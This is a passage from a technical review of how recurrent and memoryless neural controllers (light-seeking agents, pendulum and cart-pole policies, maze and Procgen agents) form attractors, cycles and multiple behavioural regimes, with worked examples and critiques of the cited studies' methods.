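Half of the successful unrestricted networks stayed in one basin throughout the task, although only three had a single attractor. A network can therefore have extra attractors that play no part in its behaviour. The constrained networks succeeded about twice as often as the unrestricted ones, but zero biases alone account for half of that gain, and the remaining difference of eight runs could be due to chance. The constrained runs started from much smaller weights, between −0.3 and 0.3 instead of −10 and 10, which may also have helped.

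### Where the monostable agents keep their mode

In the monostable controller, the hidden state moves in a rough loop through one region of the basin when the sensor is at the front and through another region when it is at the back. Buckley and colleagues compared two runs of the same controller in which the sensor changed sides in only one run. At the start of the next trial, the body hid the light from the sensor in both runs, and the hidden states stayed identical until the light came into view. The agent with the unchanged sensor then approached the light and received bursts of rising input. The agent whose sensor had moved was behaving in the wrong way for its new position, so its input fell. The hidden states diverged, and by the following trial this agent had adopted behaviour that worked.

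The same kind of unusual input pushes a bistable controller across a basin boundary. When the input stops, the bistable controller keeps its mode indefinitely, while the monostable one returns to zero from either loop.

Two things could keep the monostable agent in the right mode. The sensor's location affects the input whenever the light is visible, so the agent keeps receiving evidence of which behaviour works. Between sightings, the hidden state can carry a fading trace of the mode. With a time constant of 148, 71% of a trace remains after an average trial of 50 time units and 1% after about 680. Buckley and colleagues did not measure how much each contributes.

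Neither type of controller gives the agent two lasting regimes under the same conditions. While the sensor stays in one place, a successful agent abandons the wrong mode within about one trial, even if its network is bistable. A network can therefore have more attractors without input than the agent has regimes in closed loop.

A controller can have fewer attractors than behaviours if the agent stores information in its position. For example, a robot could move to the left wall after one cue and the right wall after another, and later use the nearby wall to decide where to turn. *Adaptive Behaviour in Evolving Robots* (Carvalho, 2017) describes robots that use their relation to the environment as memory in a delayed-response task. Solutions that combined this with internal memory did best.

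A one-neuron agent on a line shows how position can take the place of a second attractor. Its position p lies between −1 and +1, where there are walls, and its hidden state follows

x(t+1) = 0.4x(t) + 0.6p(t).

The agent moves right by 0.1 when x is positive and left by 0.1 when x is negative. If we freeze the observed position p, the network has one attractor, x = p. But an agent at the right wall observes p = +1, which keeps x positive, so the agent stays there. The same happens at the left wall with the signs reversed. The closed loop is therefore bistable, although the network is monostable at every input. Even a controller without a hidden state can have several regimes in this way.

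### Whether one attractor makes an agent more robust

If a network has only one attractor, a disturbance to its hidden state cannot leave it stuck in the wrong basin. *Evolving cognitive-behavioural dependencies in situated agents for behavioural robustness* (Fernandez-Leon, 2011) compared monostable and bistable agents that had to approach one type of object and avoid another. The labels refer to the number of steady states without a stimulus, so a "monostable" agent could still have had several attractors while observing an object.

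The disturbances affected the agents' sensors and motors, their evolved parameters (through mutations) and the structure of their networks. In the thesis *Behavioural robustness and the distributed mechanisms hypothesis*, Fernandez-Leon reports that the monostable agents tended to perform better under most, but not all, types of disturbance, and calls this tendency "small but significant". The proposed explanation is that the monostable agents depended more on their interaction with the environment. In *Behavioral robustness*, Fernandez-Leon (2012) describes several robust agents whose networks always have a single attractor. The attractor moves as the agent acts, and the hidden state keeps moving toward it. If a disturbance knocks the hidden state off course, it starts moving toward the attractor again.

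Dependence on the environment can also be a weakness. In another model from the thesis, agents that tracked a moving object were more vulnerable to disturbances of specific environmental factors if their controllers required those factors. Simulations of gene networks also suggest that how robust a bistable network is depends on the type of disturbance. *Evolution enhances mutational robustness and suppresses the emergence of a new phenotype* reports that some bistable networks tolerate mutations very poorly, whatever their fitness. But *Emergence of cooperative bistability and robustness of gene regulatory networks* finds bistable networks highly robust to noise.

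### Noise that produces separate states

Some controllers need noise to switch behaviour. The networks in *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models* (Torre, Viscione and colleagues, 2025) appear to have several discrete states when noise is present, but they stop switching without it. By contrast, Fernandez-Leon and Di Paolo (2008), in *Neural noise induces the evolution of robust behaviour by avoiding non-functional bifurcations*, evolved light-seeking agents with noisy neurons and found that they could still function when the noise was removed.

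A hidden Markov model is a random process that jumps between discrete states, each with its own output probabilities. The simplest of Torre and colleagues' six models has two states and switches between them with probability 0.05 at each step, so it stays in each for 20 steps on average. One state almost always produces output 1 and the other output 3. The networks received only fresh Gaussian noise at each step and learned to produce sequences with the same statistics. They were not agents, because their output did not influence their input, but a policy with noisy observations could use the same mechanism.

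When Torre and colleagues removed the noise and started the trained networks from random hidden states, the activity in each network converged to a single fixed point. The networks therefore did not use the obvious solution, which is to have one attractor per state and let noise occasionally push the activity from one basin to another. This held for all six models with the configuration they analyzed in detail, 150 ReLU neurons and 100 noise inputs.

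With noise, the hidden state circulates in one direction along a closed orbit that passes through slow regions. Torre and colleagues divided the state space by residency time, the average number of steps until the most likely output changes:

- In the slow regions, which they call clusters, the residency time is above 8 steps. Almost all directions are contracting, and the noise determines when the state leaves.
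- In the kick zones, it is between 2 and 8 steps. A few directions are unstable, so small deviations can grow and carry the state away from the cluster.
- In the transitions, it is below 2 steps. The state moves to the next cluster almost regardless of the noise.

To test the role of noise, they ran 30 trajectories from the same starting state with different noise. Trajectories that started in a cluster spread out, and some left it while others stayed. Trajectories that started in a transition remained close together.

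In the network trained on two states, two groups of three "kick neurons" trigger the jumps, one group for each direction. Each group is silent in the cluster it helps the network leave, close to its ReLU threshold in the kick zone, and active during the transition. Two larger populations accumulate noise and drive the kick neurons. Silencing the kick neurons, or removing the noise that reaches the population driving them, trapped the network in its current cluster. This shows that the kick neurons are necessary for the jumps, which a plot of the orbit alone could not establish. Doubling either the kick neurons' activity or the noise made the state overshoot the next cluster.

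The number of slow regions need not match the number of states in the model. For chains of three, four and five states, the networks reproduced the intermediate output probabilities by changing how the output weights map the hidden state to outputs, without adding slow regions to the orbit.

Analysing the network without noise does not fully show how it behaves with noise. A ReLU neuron whose total input is zero-mean Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ has an average output of about 0.4σ, but its output is 0 if the input is fixed at its mean. Noise therefore acts partly like a constant input, which could create or remove stable states. A further test would run the network from different hidden states with the same recorded noise and check whether the trajectories merge. Torre and colleagues instead varied the noise and kept the starting state fixed.

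### Telling the explanations apart

An agent may keep moving right after one history and left after another because its network has two attractors, because the network is in a slow transient, or because the environment stores the memory. The example neuron x(t+1) = tanh(2x(t)) illustrates the first case, and the agent on a line illustrates the third. An example of the second is a neuron with x(t+1) = 0.999x(t), which one history sets to +1 and the other to −1. All three agents choose their direction by the sign of x.

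| Test | Bistable neuron | Slow neuron | Agent on a line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference between the two hidden states after 200 steps at the same frozen input | 1.92 | 1.64 | practically 0 |
| The same after 10,000 steps | 1.92 | 0.00009 | practically 0 |
| Replace the hidden state with one from the other mode | switches | switches | returns to its old mode |
| Move the agent to where it would be in the other mode | no change | no change | switches |

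Freezing the input separates attractors from slow transients only if the run is long enough. If the slowest eigenvalue is λ, differences shrink with a time constant of τ = −1/ln|λ| steps, and shrinking from D to ε takes about τ ln(D/ε) steps. For the slow neuron, τ is about 1,000, so shrinking the difference from 2 to 10⁻⁴ takes about 9,900 steps. Feedback can slow a network down, so the time constants of individual neurons can be misleading. In the equation of Buckley and colleagues, a neuron with time constant τₙ, zero bias and self-weight w between 0 and 1 returns to zero with a time constant of τₙ/(1−w), which is ten times τₙ if w is 0.9. A practical check is to keep doubling the run length. The difference levels off if the runs are approaching two fixed points, and keeps shrinking if it is a slow transient.

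The frozen input should be one the agent receives. With a constant bias of −1, the example neuron would have one attractor at zero input but two at an input of 1. The starting states should include hidden states recorded in each mode, not only random ones.

Recovery from a disturbance does not prove that a network has an attractor. *Encoding sensory and motor patterns as time-invariant trajectories in recurrent neural networks* describes a network that transcribes spoken digits by following a learned transient. After a strong disturbance partway through, its output deviated briefly and then returned to its normal path.

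The two resets show where the memory is, but neither is conclusive alone. A bistable network can also return to its old mode after a hidden-state reset if it has only one attractor under the current observation, as when the two-neuron robot has an obstacle on one side only. Moving the agent can likewise switch a bistable network if the new observation removes its current attractor. The frozen-input runs are needed to rule out these cases. Replacing the hidden state with one from the other mode is also better than setting it to zero, since zero may lie on the basin boundary or in the basin the network is already in.

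The light-seeking task partly resets the environment, because the light moves at the start of every trial while the hidden state carries over. The agents keep their mode, so they cannot be storing it only in their position relative to the light. The network could still recover the mode from the sensor's location, which does not change. Keeping the agent in darkness would distinguish a monostable network from a bistable one. If the slowest time constant is 148, a monostable network loses practically all trace of its mode within 1,500 time units and has to rediscover where its sensor is, while a bistable one should resume the right behaviour as soon as the light returns.

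## Pendulum controllers whose good and bad behaviour coexist

A controller without a hidden state has no attractors of its own, so any lasting regimes must come from its feedback loop with the environment. Cyranka, Church and Lessard (2023), in *Worrisome Properties of Neural Network Controllers and Their Symbolic Representations*, studied such controllers on two standard tasks. They proved that one controller, which balances a pendulum from most starting positions, also has orbits in which the pendulum spins forever.

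### The tasks and the controllers

The pendulum is a rod with a motor at its pivot. Its angle θ from upright follows

θ″ = 15 sin θ + 3a,

and the simulator limits the motor torque a to ±2. Gravity can therefore accelerate the rod by up to 15 and the motor by only 6. More than about 24° from upright, the motor cannot hold the rod against gravity, so the controller has to swing it back and forth to get it up. The reward at each step is −θ² − 0.1ω² − 0.001a², where ω is the angular velocity, and an episode has 200 steps of 0.05 seconds. In the second task, the cart-pole swing-up, the controller pushes a cart along a track to raise a pole and balance it. The reward is cos θ at each of 500 steps, and the episode ends early if the cart leaves the track.

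The torque depends only on the current angle and velocity, so the pendulum and controller form an autonomous system with two state variables and no input to freeze. The simulator's integration scheme is also part of this system. The standard pendulum simulator uses semi-implicit Euler, which updates the velocity and then uses the new velocity to update the angle. Explicit Euler uses the old values for both updates, which adds energy to a swinging pendulum. At a step of 0.05, small swings around the hanging position gain nearly 4% in energy per step.

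Cyranka and colleagues first trained a deep network for each task with TD3, a reinforcement-learning algorithm for continuous actions. They then fitted simpler controllers to its outputs: a network with a single small hidden layer, and algebraic formulas of various lengths. Imitation alone was not enough, as one formula averaged −1,061 on the pendulum, compared with −149 for the deep network. They therefore tuned the formulas' constants to increase the return, using either gradient descent through the simulator or CMA-ES, an evolutionary optimiser. Similarly, when Ger and Barak trained a recurrent network to copy a teacher's outputs, its closed-loop performance became much worse before recovering, even though its copying error fell.

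### Searching for the worst starts

Cyranka and colleagues looked for failures by using CMA-ES to search for starting states that led to the largest total penalty over 1,000 steps for the pendulum and 2,000 for the cart-pole. They call a trajectory persistent if it always stays at least ε away from the target state. A persistent periodic orbit is a persistent trajectory that repeats forever.

A very low return does not prove that there is a bad regime. The worst pendulum trajectory the researchers found for one distilled formula earned −9,869.6, or −1,000π², which is the return of a pendulum that hangs motionless for 1,000 steps. The formula gives zero torque in exactly this position, but the slightest deviation grows, so the position has practically no basin of attraction. Another formula's trajectory earned about −7,527 over 1,000 steps of 0.0125 seconds (12.5 seconds in total) because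 it stayed close to an unstable orbit, but it approached the upright position after 17.8 seconds. For each bad trajectory, the researchers therefore used Newton's method to look for a nearby periodic orbit and then tried to prove that the orbit exists.

### Proving that an orbit exists

Let g be one step of the closed loop. A list of m states X = (x₀, …, xₘ₋₁) is a periodic orbit if g takes each state to the next and the last back to the first, ignoring whole turns of the angle. Subtracting the states g produces from the states in the list gives a vector G(X), which is zero exactly when X is an orbit. For a pendulum orbit of 37 steps, X has 74 numbers.

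The search supplies a candidate X̄ with G(X̄) close to zero. The proof uses the Newton-like map

T(X) = X − A·G(X),

where A is an approximate inverse of DG(X̄), the Jacobian of G at the candidate. It needs three bounds:

- Y bounds the first correction, ‖A·G(X̄)‖.
- Z₀ bounds the error of the approximate inverse, ‖I − A·DG(X̄)‖.
- Z₂ bounds ‖A·(DG(X) − DG(X̄))‖ for every X within a chosen radius r* of the candidate.

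If Z₀ + Z₂ is below 1, T brings any two points within this radius closer together. If Y/(1 − Z₀ − Z₂) is also no larger than r*, T maps the ball of radius r* around X̄ into itself. By Banach's fixed-point theorem, T then has exactly one fixed point in the ball, and this point is a true orbit.

The same test can be done by hand for the example neuron x(t+1) = tanh(2x(t)), with G(x) = x − tanh(2x). For the candidate fixed point 0.958, A = 1.2 and r* = 0.01 give Y ≈ 0.0005 and Z₀ + Z₂ ≈ 0.009. The neuron therefore has exactly one fixed point within 0.01 of the candidate, and that fixed point is within about 0.0005 of the candidate.

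To exclude rounding errors, Cyranka and colleagues computed the bounds with interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with an interval that is certain to contain it. The intervals widened with each step along a trajectory, and one pendulum trajectory of 1,000 steps required 163-bit precision. The orbit proof largely avoids this widening because it evaluates each step from its own candidate state, without carrying over the intervals from earlier steps.

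At the prescribed step size, an oscillation may be quasi-periodic, meaning it never repeats exactly. When a proof failed at that step size, Cyranka and colleagues treated the step size as another unknown and proved that a periodic orbit exists at a slightly different value.

### A pendulum that never stops turning

The clearest failure occurs in the simulator used for training. One formula, tuned by gradient descent, is

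a = −[(1.303ω + 4.180 sin θ) cos θ + 0.364 sin θ] / 0.519.

Cyranka and colleagues proved that five periodic orbits exist for this controller when the pendulum is simulated with semi-implicit Euler and a step of exactly 0.05. In each orbit, the pendulum makes a full turn every 35 to 38 steps, or about 1.8 seconds, and the reward never rises above −0.18.

In a 37-step orbit, the pendulum passes the lowest point at close to 8 radians per second, the simulator's speed limit. The motor brakes at full torque for most of the upper half, but the pendulum still passes the upright position at about 2 radians per second. About 25° further on, it has slowed to 0.9 radians per second, but gravity there already exceeds the strongest braking torque, so it falls down the other side. In the lower half, the motor pushes in the direction of motion, as it must to swing up a pendulum at rest. This restores the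 energy that braking removed and sustains the orbit. The average penalty is about 3.5 per step, or roughly 700 per episode.

The formula is symmetric, so the pendulum can also rotate in the opposite direction. The closed loop therefore has three regimes, one of balancing and two of rotation, although the controller has no memory.

Cyranka and colleagues state that all the orbits they proved to exist are stable, reasoning that an evolutionary search would be unlikely to find an unstable one. Their theorem does not establish stability, because the same test would succeed at the unstable point x = 0 in the example neuron. Newton's method can also converge to unstable orbits. The 37-step orbit appears to be unstable, since linearising the update along it shows a small deviation growing more than tenfold per turn. A pendulum that starts 0.02 radians away from the orbit falls out of step with it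 within one turn, but continues to rotate.

So the attractor is probably a band of slightly irregular rotation that contains many unstable periodic orbits. This would explain why orbits of 35, 37 and 38 steps coexist at the same settings. It also means the number of proved orbits is not the number of regimes.

### How much depends on the simulator

The table gives the average return and standard deviation over 100 episodes with a step of 0.05, and the number of orbits proved in each simulator. The two distilled formulas are the same length. The published formula, from earlier work by Landajuela and colleagues, divides by cos θ.

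| Pendulum controller | Return, training simulator | Return, explicit Euler | Orbits proved, training simulator | Orbits proved, other schemes or steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep network | −149 ± 86 | −138 ± 77 | 0 | 0 |
| Ten-neuron network | −157 ± 99 | −304 ± 308 | 0 | 0 |
| Published formula | −150 ± 87 | −703 ± 445 | 0 | 10 |
| Formula tuned by CMA-ES | −165 ± 113 | −659 ± 461 | 0 | 13 |
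| Formula tuned by gradient descent | −207 ± 183 | −604 ± 490 | 5 | 17 |

Cyranka and colleagues distilled ten formulas in all and proved that 109 orbits exist for them, some of which are mirror images of each other. Only the formula in the last row has orbits proved to exist under semi-implicit Euler. The proofs for the other nine require explicit Euler, which adds energy that helps keep the pendulum turning.

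However, an orbit that is absent from the training simulator but present in the other one may still occur in a real pendulum. With the published formula, all 100 simulated starts balanced in the training simulator, but both schemes have proved orbits at smaller steps. At a step of 0.01, one turn takes 1.66 seconds with explicit Euler and 2.02 with semi-implicit Euler. At 0.001, the times are 1.84 and 1.87. Since the two schemes converge as the step shrinks, a real pendulum with this controller would probably rotate too, and the coarse step used in training hides the problem.

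From these results, Cyranka and colleagues conjecture that controllers with more parameters are more robust. The ranking in the table fits this conjecture, but they examined only one deep network per task and tuned the simpler controllers differently. Their failure to find an orbit for the deep pendulum network also does not prove that none exists.

### The cart-pole and the deep network's orbit

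The standard cart-pole simulator uses explicit Euler integration with a step of 0.01. In this simulator, the deep network averaged 383, a 25-neuron network 333 and a formula 334. With semi-implicit Euler, the deep network still averaged 381, but the 25-neuron network fell to 273 and the formula to 220.

Many of the worst trajectories keep the pole almost upright while the cart moves away faster and faster. The reward cos θ does not measure the cart's motion, so the search used a penalty that also counts the squared speeds of the cart and pole, and the search ignored the end of the track. Over 2,000 steps in the standard simulator, the worst penalties were about 29,900 for the formula and 521 for the small network. The deep network's worst score in that simulator was still better than zero, but its penalty reached about 396,000 with semi-implicit Euler and half the step size. In an ordinary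 episode, such runs would soon end because the cart leaves the track, so they are failures but not lasting regimes of the benchmark.

Cyranka and colleagues also proved periodic orbits for the deep cart-pole network, which has hidden layers of 400 and 300 units. They believe this was the first such proof for a deep controller. Two of the orbits, with 69 and 74 steps, occur at step sizes near 0.01, and the other two, with 138 and 141 steps, occur near 0.005. All four proofs required shifting the step size by up to 2%. In each orbit the pole wobbles by 3° to 3.5° about every 0.7 seconds. The average penalty is about −0.9, where −1 is perfect, so the network is balancing the pole. The orbits count as persistent only because ε is as small as 0.036.

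### What an average return conceals

Suppose 1% of starts lead to a return of −1,000 and the rest to −150. The average is then 0.99 × (−150) + 0.01 × (−1,000) = −158.5, only 8.5 below the return of a controller that never fails. If the standard deviation is 86, as for the deep pendulum network, the average of 100 episodes has a standard error of 8.6. A 100-episode test therefore could not reliably detect the difference.

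The published pendulum formula comes close to this example. With semi-implicit Euler and half the usual time step, some simulated starts end in a lasting oscillation, but the average return is only slightly lower than in the training simulator. It is −318 over twice as many steps, which corresponds to −159, compared with −150 in training.

The spread can be more informative. For the 25-neuron cart-pole network with semi-implicit Euler, Cyranka and colleagues report an average penalty of 1,413 with a standard deviation of 9,670. A single episode with a penalty near 97,000 among 99 ordinary ones would produce both figures. For the pendulum formula tuned by gradient descent, −207 ± 183 is roughly what we would expect if a tenth of the starts ended in rotation and the rest did as well as the deep network. But the spread only helps if the test includes a bad start, so they searched for bad starts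 directly.

### What a recurrent network adds

With a recurrent controller, the pendulum's angle and velocity no longer determine what happens next. The same angle and velocity can lie in the basin of balancing with one hidden state and in the basin of rotation with another, so changing the hidden state alone could switch the agent between the two. The proof method still applies if g updates the pendulum and the hidden state together. But with 64 hidden units, a 37-step orbit has 2,442 unknowns instead of 74, and a search for bad starting states has to cover 66 dimensions.

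Huang, Singh and Rajan (2024), in *Learning Dynamics and Geometry in Recurrent Neural Controllers*, used policy gradients to train agents with 64 recurrent tanh units on the same pendulum task. Some agents observed only the angle, so they had to infer the velocity from successive observations. In these agents, a stable fixed point associated with the upright pendulum appeared early in training and gradually moved towards the goal's representation in hidden-state space. An unstable fixed point associated with the hanging pendulum appeared later. The physical pendulum has the opposite stability, since without a motor it is stable when hanging and unstable when upright.

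Across five training runs, the closer the stable point was to its final position, the closer the reward was to its final level. Huang and colleagues also used the Jacobian's eigenvalues to estimate how long the network retained its inputs. The longest retention time rose early in training and then fell, which they interpreted as the network gathering information widely at first and later keeping only what the task requires.

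These are fixed points of the network alone, so they do not show whether the closed loop has a bad regime. The memoryless formula has no internal fixed points, yet the pendulum it controls can keep rotating in either direction. Huang and colleagues did not search for such failures. That search would require applying the method of Cyranka and colleagues to the joint state.

The joint state also matters when there is only one target. In Ger and Barak's mass-pushing task, the coupled system is unstable early in training, and the loss soon plateaus. It stays there until the recurrent weights form an estimate of velocity and the coupled eigenvalues move inside the unit circle. A stable loop in their linear model has only one attractor, so several regimes require a nonlinearity, such as the pendulum's gravity and torque limit.

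A closed loop can also remain in a good region without settling into a fixed point or a cycle. In *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Young and Pugeault (2024) measured the largest Lyapunov exponent, the average exponential rate at which two nearby trajectories separate, on a cart-pole swing-up task. The exponent was negative for two memoryless types of agent, so nearby trajectories merged. It was slightly positive for Dreamer V3, which carries a recurrent state, although its rewards converged. Dreamer V3 differs from the other agents in many ways, so recurrence may not be the cause. The exponent also doesn't show how many regimes exist, because it can be negative in each of several basins.

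## Maze and video-game agents that settle into cycles

An agent that repeatedly plays the same level receives similar observations in every episode. If it keeps its hidden state between episodes, this repetition can drive the network into a cycle with a period of exactly one episode. Li and colleagues found such cycles in trained agents that solve mazes and play video games. As with the pendulum, the closed loop as a whole settles, but here the network adds hundreds of dimensions to it.

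### Episodes that share a memory

The mazes are 10 × 10 grids in which each cell has a 30% chance of being an obstacle. The agent sees only the 3 × 3 cells around it and moves in four directions. A trial consists of several episodes in the same maze. When the agent reaches the goal, it returns to the start but keeps its hidden state, so it can use what it found in earlier episodes. Li and colleagues trained agents with evolution strategies, which test random variations of the weights and favour the better ones. The score depended on the length of the last path in the trial. They trained other agents with PPO on Procgen, a set of arcade games with randomly generated levels, and let them play each level two to five times in a row. The networks were plain recurrent networks, GRUs and Mamba networks.

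After a few episodes, the agents usually repeated one route, and the hidden state traced a closed loop when plotted along its main directions of variance. A loop that looks closed in such a plot can still have a gap in other dimensions, so Li and colleagues measured the distance between the hidden states at the start and end of a loop in the full space. The distance was around 10⁻⁵. They show loops from eight Procgen games. When networks of different types played the same level, their loops had similar shapes.

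### Resets as jumps

The joint state is x = (s, h), where s is the state of the environment and h is the network's hidden state. During an episode, x follows the rules of the game and the network. When s enters D, the set of states that end an episode, including the goal, s jumps to the start and h stays the same. Systems that combine ordinary motion with such jumps are called hybrid dynamical systems.

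The bifurcation theory in the first section requires a differentiable update rule, and this one is not differentiable at the border of D. Two states on opposite sides of the border can be arbitrarily close, yet one leads to the next cell and the other to the start of the maze. The same happens wherever two actions tie for the highest probability. In a grid maze, the agent's position is also discrete, so the update rule has no derivative with respect to it.

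Part of the theory still applies if the agent always takes its most probable action, because a disturbance to h too small to change any action leaves the observations and resets unchanged. The eigenvalue test for cycles then applies to the product of the network's T Jacobians over an episode of T steps. But the cycle can also vanish when a slight change to the weights or the maze changes which of two actions is more probable at a single step. Like border collisions in ReLU networks, this cannot be predicted from the eigenvalues.

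### Measuring whether nearby runs converge

To test stability without derivatives, Li and colleagues ran pairs of simulations that differed only by a tiny disturbance. If δ(t) is the distance between the two joint states at step t, the finite-time Lyapunov indicator over K steps is

λ(t, K) = 1/(K − 1) · Σₖ log[δ(t+k+1)/δ(t+k)], with k running from 0 to K − 1.

The value is negative if the two runs came closer together and positive if they moved apart. With K = 1,000, the values for trained agents were mostly negative in all three settings shown: GRUs trained with evolution strategies on mazes, and GRUs and Mamba networks trained with PPO on the Procgen game Jumper. Networks with random weights had positive values, which Li and colleagues interpret as chaos.

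The intermediate distances cancel in the sum, which leaves λ = log[δ(t+K)/δ(t)]/(K − 1), so the indicator depends only on the first and last distances. If a disturbance of 10⁻⁶ ends in a distance of 1, λ is 0.014, whether the distance grew steadily or jumped when one of the agents took a different turn. λ would also be positive if both agents followed the same cycle but one lagged a step behind. The positive values therefore show that untrained agents are sensitive to small disturbances, but they don't establish chaos.

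Negative values are good evidence that the trained agents' behaviour is stable, but a fixed point would also produce them. The closed loops in the hidden state are the evidence that the behaviour is a cycle.

Li and colleagues also added random noise to the hidden state at one step and plotted the states that followed. In the mazes and most games, the state soon returned to its loop. But in Bossfight and Bigfish, it wandered for much longer and returned to a stable pattern only on some levels. The enemies and fish in these games keep moving whatever the agent does, and the agent mostly has to react to them, so the observations repeat less exactly.

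Li and colleagues also examined 50 successive states on one maze agent's cycle. At each state, they linearised the motion without its input, treating time as continuous, and found only eigenvalues with negative real parts. This adds little evidence that the cycle is stable, because some updates that meet this criterion are unstable in discrete time. The example neuron with a self-weight of −2 meets it at x = 0, where the eigenvalue is −2 − 1 = −3, but the neuron leaves that point for a two-step cycle. Eigenvalues at separate points also can't show whether the whole cycle is stable, since a product of matrices can have large eigenvalues even if those of each factor are zero.

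### How repetition entrains the network

Once an agent follows the same route in every episode, its network receives a periodic sequence of observations. Li and colleagues prove that such a sequence forces the hidden state into a cycle if there is a region of hidden states that the network cannot leave, and in which every update multiplies the distance between any two states by at most a fixed factor c < 1.

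The proof uses the map from the hidden state at the start of one episode to the hidden state at the start of the next. This map applies T updates, so it multiplies the distance between two states by at most cᵀ. By Banach's fixed-point theorem, exactly one state in the region returns to itself after an episode, and all others approach it over repeated episodes. With c = 0.9 and episodes of 20 steps, a difference falls to at most 12% of its original size after one episode and to less than 0.003% after five.

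The theorem allows one cycle per region, and a network can have several regions. Suppose the input u of the example neuron alternates between +0.3 and −0.3. A neuron that starts near +1 ends up alternating between 0.974 and 0.928, and one that starts near −1 ends up alternating between −0.974 and −0.928. Both cycles are stable responses to the same input. The theorem also requires that such a region exist, and a network that oscillates on its own may not have one.

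Li and colleagues describe the repeated observations as a "periodically-kicked drive", a term from research on oscillators that receive regular pushes. Lin and Young (2010), in *Dynamics of Periodically-kicked Oscillators*, review how regular kicks can make a stable oscillator chaotic through shear, meaning that the state moves around at a different speed off the cycle than on it. In the model studied in *Shear-Induced Chaos* (2007), each kick pushes the state off its cycle by an amount that depends on where it is, and shear turns this displacement into a gain or loss of time as the state returns. If the shear and kicks are strong and the return is slow, nearby states can end up far apart. A periodic input therefore guarantees a periodic response only in a network that contracts.

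### The search from 100,000 hidden states

To see which cycles a fixed sequence of observations can produce, Li and colleagues recorded the observations and actions of one complete loop. They drew 100,000 random hidden states for the same trained network and fed each the recorded observations over and over for 1,000 steps. They then played the sequence once more and kept a state only if

1. the hidden state at the end of the sequence was almost the same as at the beginning, and
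2. the network chose exactly the recorded action at every step.

The second condition is needed because the network's actions have no effect during the replay. In a real maze, an agent that chose a different action would see something else next, and the cycle would break.

For a GRU policy, many different closed orbits passed the first test, but most of them failed the second. Li and colleagues call the ones that failed "ghost orbits". Those that passed both tests formed small, separate clusters.

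The ghost orbits suggest that the network is multistable in open loop, because the same periodic input leads to different lasting responses. The number of orbits is less certain, because a slowly drifting hidden state can be mistaken for a closed orbit and the test rejects any cycle that takes two episodes to repeat. The share of starting states that reach an orbit is also a poor estimate of how often an agent would reach one. A GRU that starts from zero always keeps its units between −1 and +1, but the starting states are drawn from a standard normal distribution, which puts about a third of their values outside this range.

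No orbit of an untrained network passed both tests. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that training creates the cycles, but a random network would fail the second test anyway, because picking among four actions at random reproduces a 20-step sequence about once in 10¹² attempts. The ghost orbits in the trained network are better evidence that repeated observations alone do not produce a working cycle.

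### Similar routes have similar cycles

Li and colleagues next compared the cycles with the routes they produce. They represented each cycle by the average of its hidden states, and each route by an image that is brightest along the path and fades with distance from it, so that similar routes give similar images. They used canonical correlation analysis to find the weighted sum of hidden units and the weighted sum of pixels that correlate most strongly across all the samples, then a second such pair uncorrelated with the first, and so on.

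The correlations were above 0.7 for all ten pairs examined, in mazes and in Procgen games. The distances between pairs of cycles also correlated with the distances between the corresponding routes, at 0.95 for Mamba agents in mazes, 0.85 for Mamba agents in Jumper and 0.75 for GRU agents in Jumper.

The control used random hidden states that would make an untrained network choose the same actions, and the correlations collapsed after three pairs. This rules out the actions alone as the explanation for the match. But these states were noise, drawn afresh at every step, so they could contain no information about the observations. A stricter control would compare the trained network with an untrained one that received the real observations, because the untrained network would also carry some information about the route.

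### Starting an agent with the right memory

The injection test shows more directly that the hidden state guides the agent. A maze agent that starts with an empty memory has to explore, and it most often takes about 250 steps to settle on its final route. When Li and colleagues started the agent with a hidden state from its settled cycle, it most often took about 50 steps.

They then used the pairs from the correlation analysis to find out which part of the hidden state matters. When they kept only the directions that correlate best with the route and replaced the rest with noise, the peak stayed at 50. When they replaced only the best-correlated directions, the peak went back to 250.

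So the agent's knowledge of the maze is in those directions. Agents with the right memory and agents with a scrambled one typically both settle, only at different times, so the peaks are not evidence of two regimes. A disturbance that wipes out the relevant memory adds about 200 steps of exploration, during which the agent regains the information from the maze. In this respect the maze agents resemble the monostable light-seekers of Buckley and colleagues. However, the peaks would not show rare failures, so some runs could have ended in a bad loop.

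### One maze, one cycle?

A fixed maze can have several cycles in principle. Imagine a T-shaped maze with equal rewards in both arms and an agent with a single hidden unit,

x(t+1) = 0.9x(t) + 0.1o(t).

The observation o is 0 for four steps in the corridor, then −1 for four steps in the left arm or +1 for four steps in the right arm. At the junction, the agent turns right if x is positive and left if it is negative. At the end of the arm, it returns to the start with x unchanged. An agent that starts an episode at x = 0.604 reaches the junction at 0.396, turns right and finishes at 0.604, so it turns right in every episode. By symmetry, an agent that starts at −0.604 always turns left. These two cycles are coexisting attractors of the closed loop. A brief disturbance that lowers x by more than 0.396 at the junction permanently turns a right-turning agent into a left-turning one.

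Li and colleagues do not show that this happens in their mazes. Each of their comparisons with behaviour uses 20,000 cycles, one from each of 20,000 different levels. The maze acts like a parameter, and changing it changes which cycle exists. Li and colleagues include the positions of the obstacles in s, so formally all the cycles belong to one large system. But a disturbance to the hidden state cannot move an obstacle, so it cannot take the agent from one maze's cycle to another's.

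The search from 100,000 states covered a single level and found several clusters of valid orbits. All of these orbits reproduce the same recorded actions and so lead to the same route, which means the clusters are not separate regimes of behaviour, though they may be different memories.

A maze with two equally short routes would decide the question. One could record a loop along each route and check whether both pass the filter, or give an agent on one route a hidden state from the other and see whether it stays there. Injecting a state from a different maze would show whether a wrong memory can trap the agent. The training procedure may make such traps hard to notice. According to the pseudocode, though not the accompanying text, the hidden state is set to zero when an agent runs out of time in a maze, so an agent caught in a useless loop would start the next episode without the memory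 that kept it there.

### Many cycles in a network with one equilibrium per input

Mamba agents settle into as many different cycles as the others, although a network of this kind has only one equilibrium for a constant input. As with the agent on a line, the environment can produce the additional cycles. The hidden unit of the T-maze agent above is also linear, and if we repeatedly feed it the observations from a right turn, the value of x at the start of each episode approaches 0.604 regardless of its initial value. The agent has two cycles only in closed loop, where its turns determine what it observes.

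The same reasoning applies to a Mamba layer, which multiplies its state by an input-dependent diagonal matrix and adds an input-dependent term (Halloran, Gulati and Roysdon, 2024, *Mamba State-Space Models Are Lyapunov-Stable Learners*). Over an episode with given observations, the state h therefore becomes Ph + q, where P is the product of all the diagonal matrices. If every entry of P has magnitude below 1, exactly one state returns to itself. A different maze produces different observations, which change P, q and the cycle. A Mamba agent can have two cycles in the same maze only if its observations differ between them.

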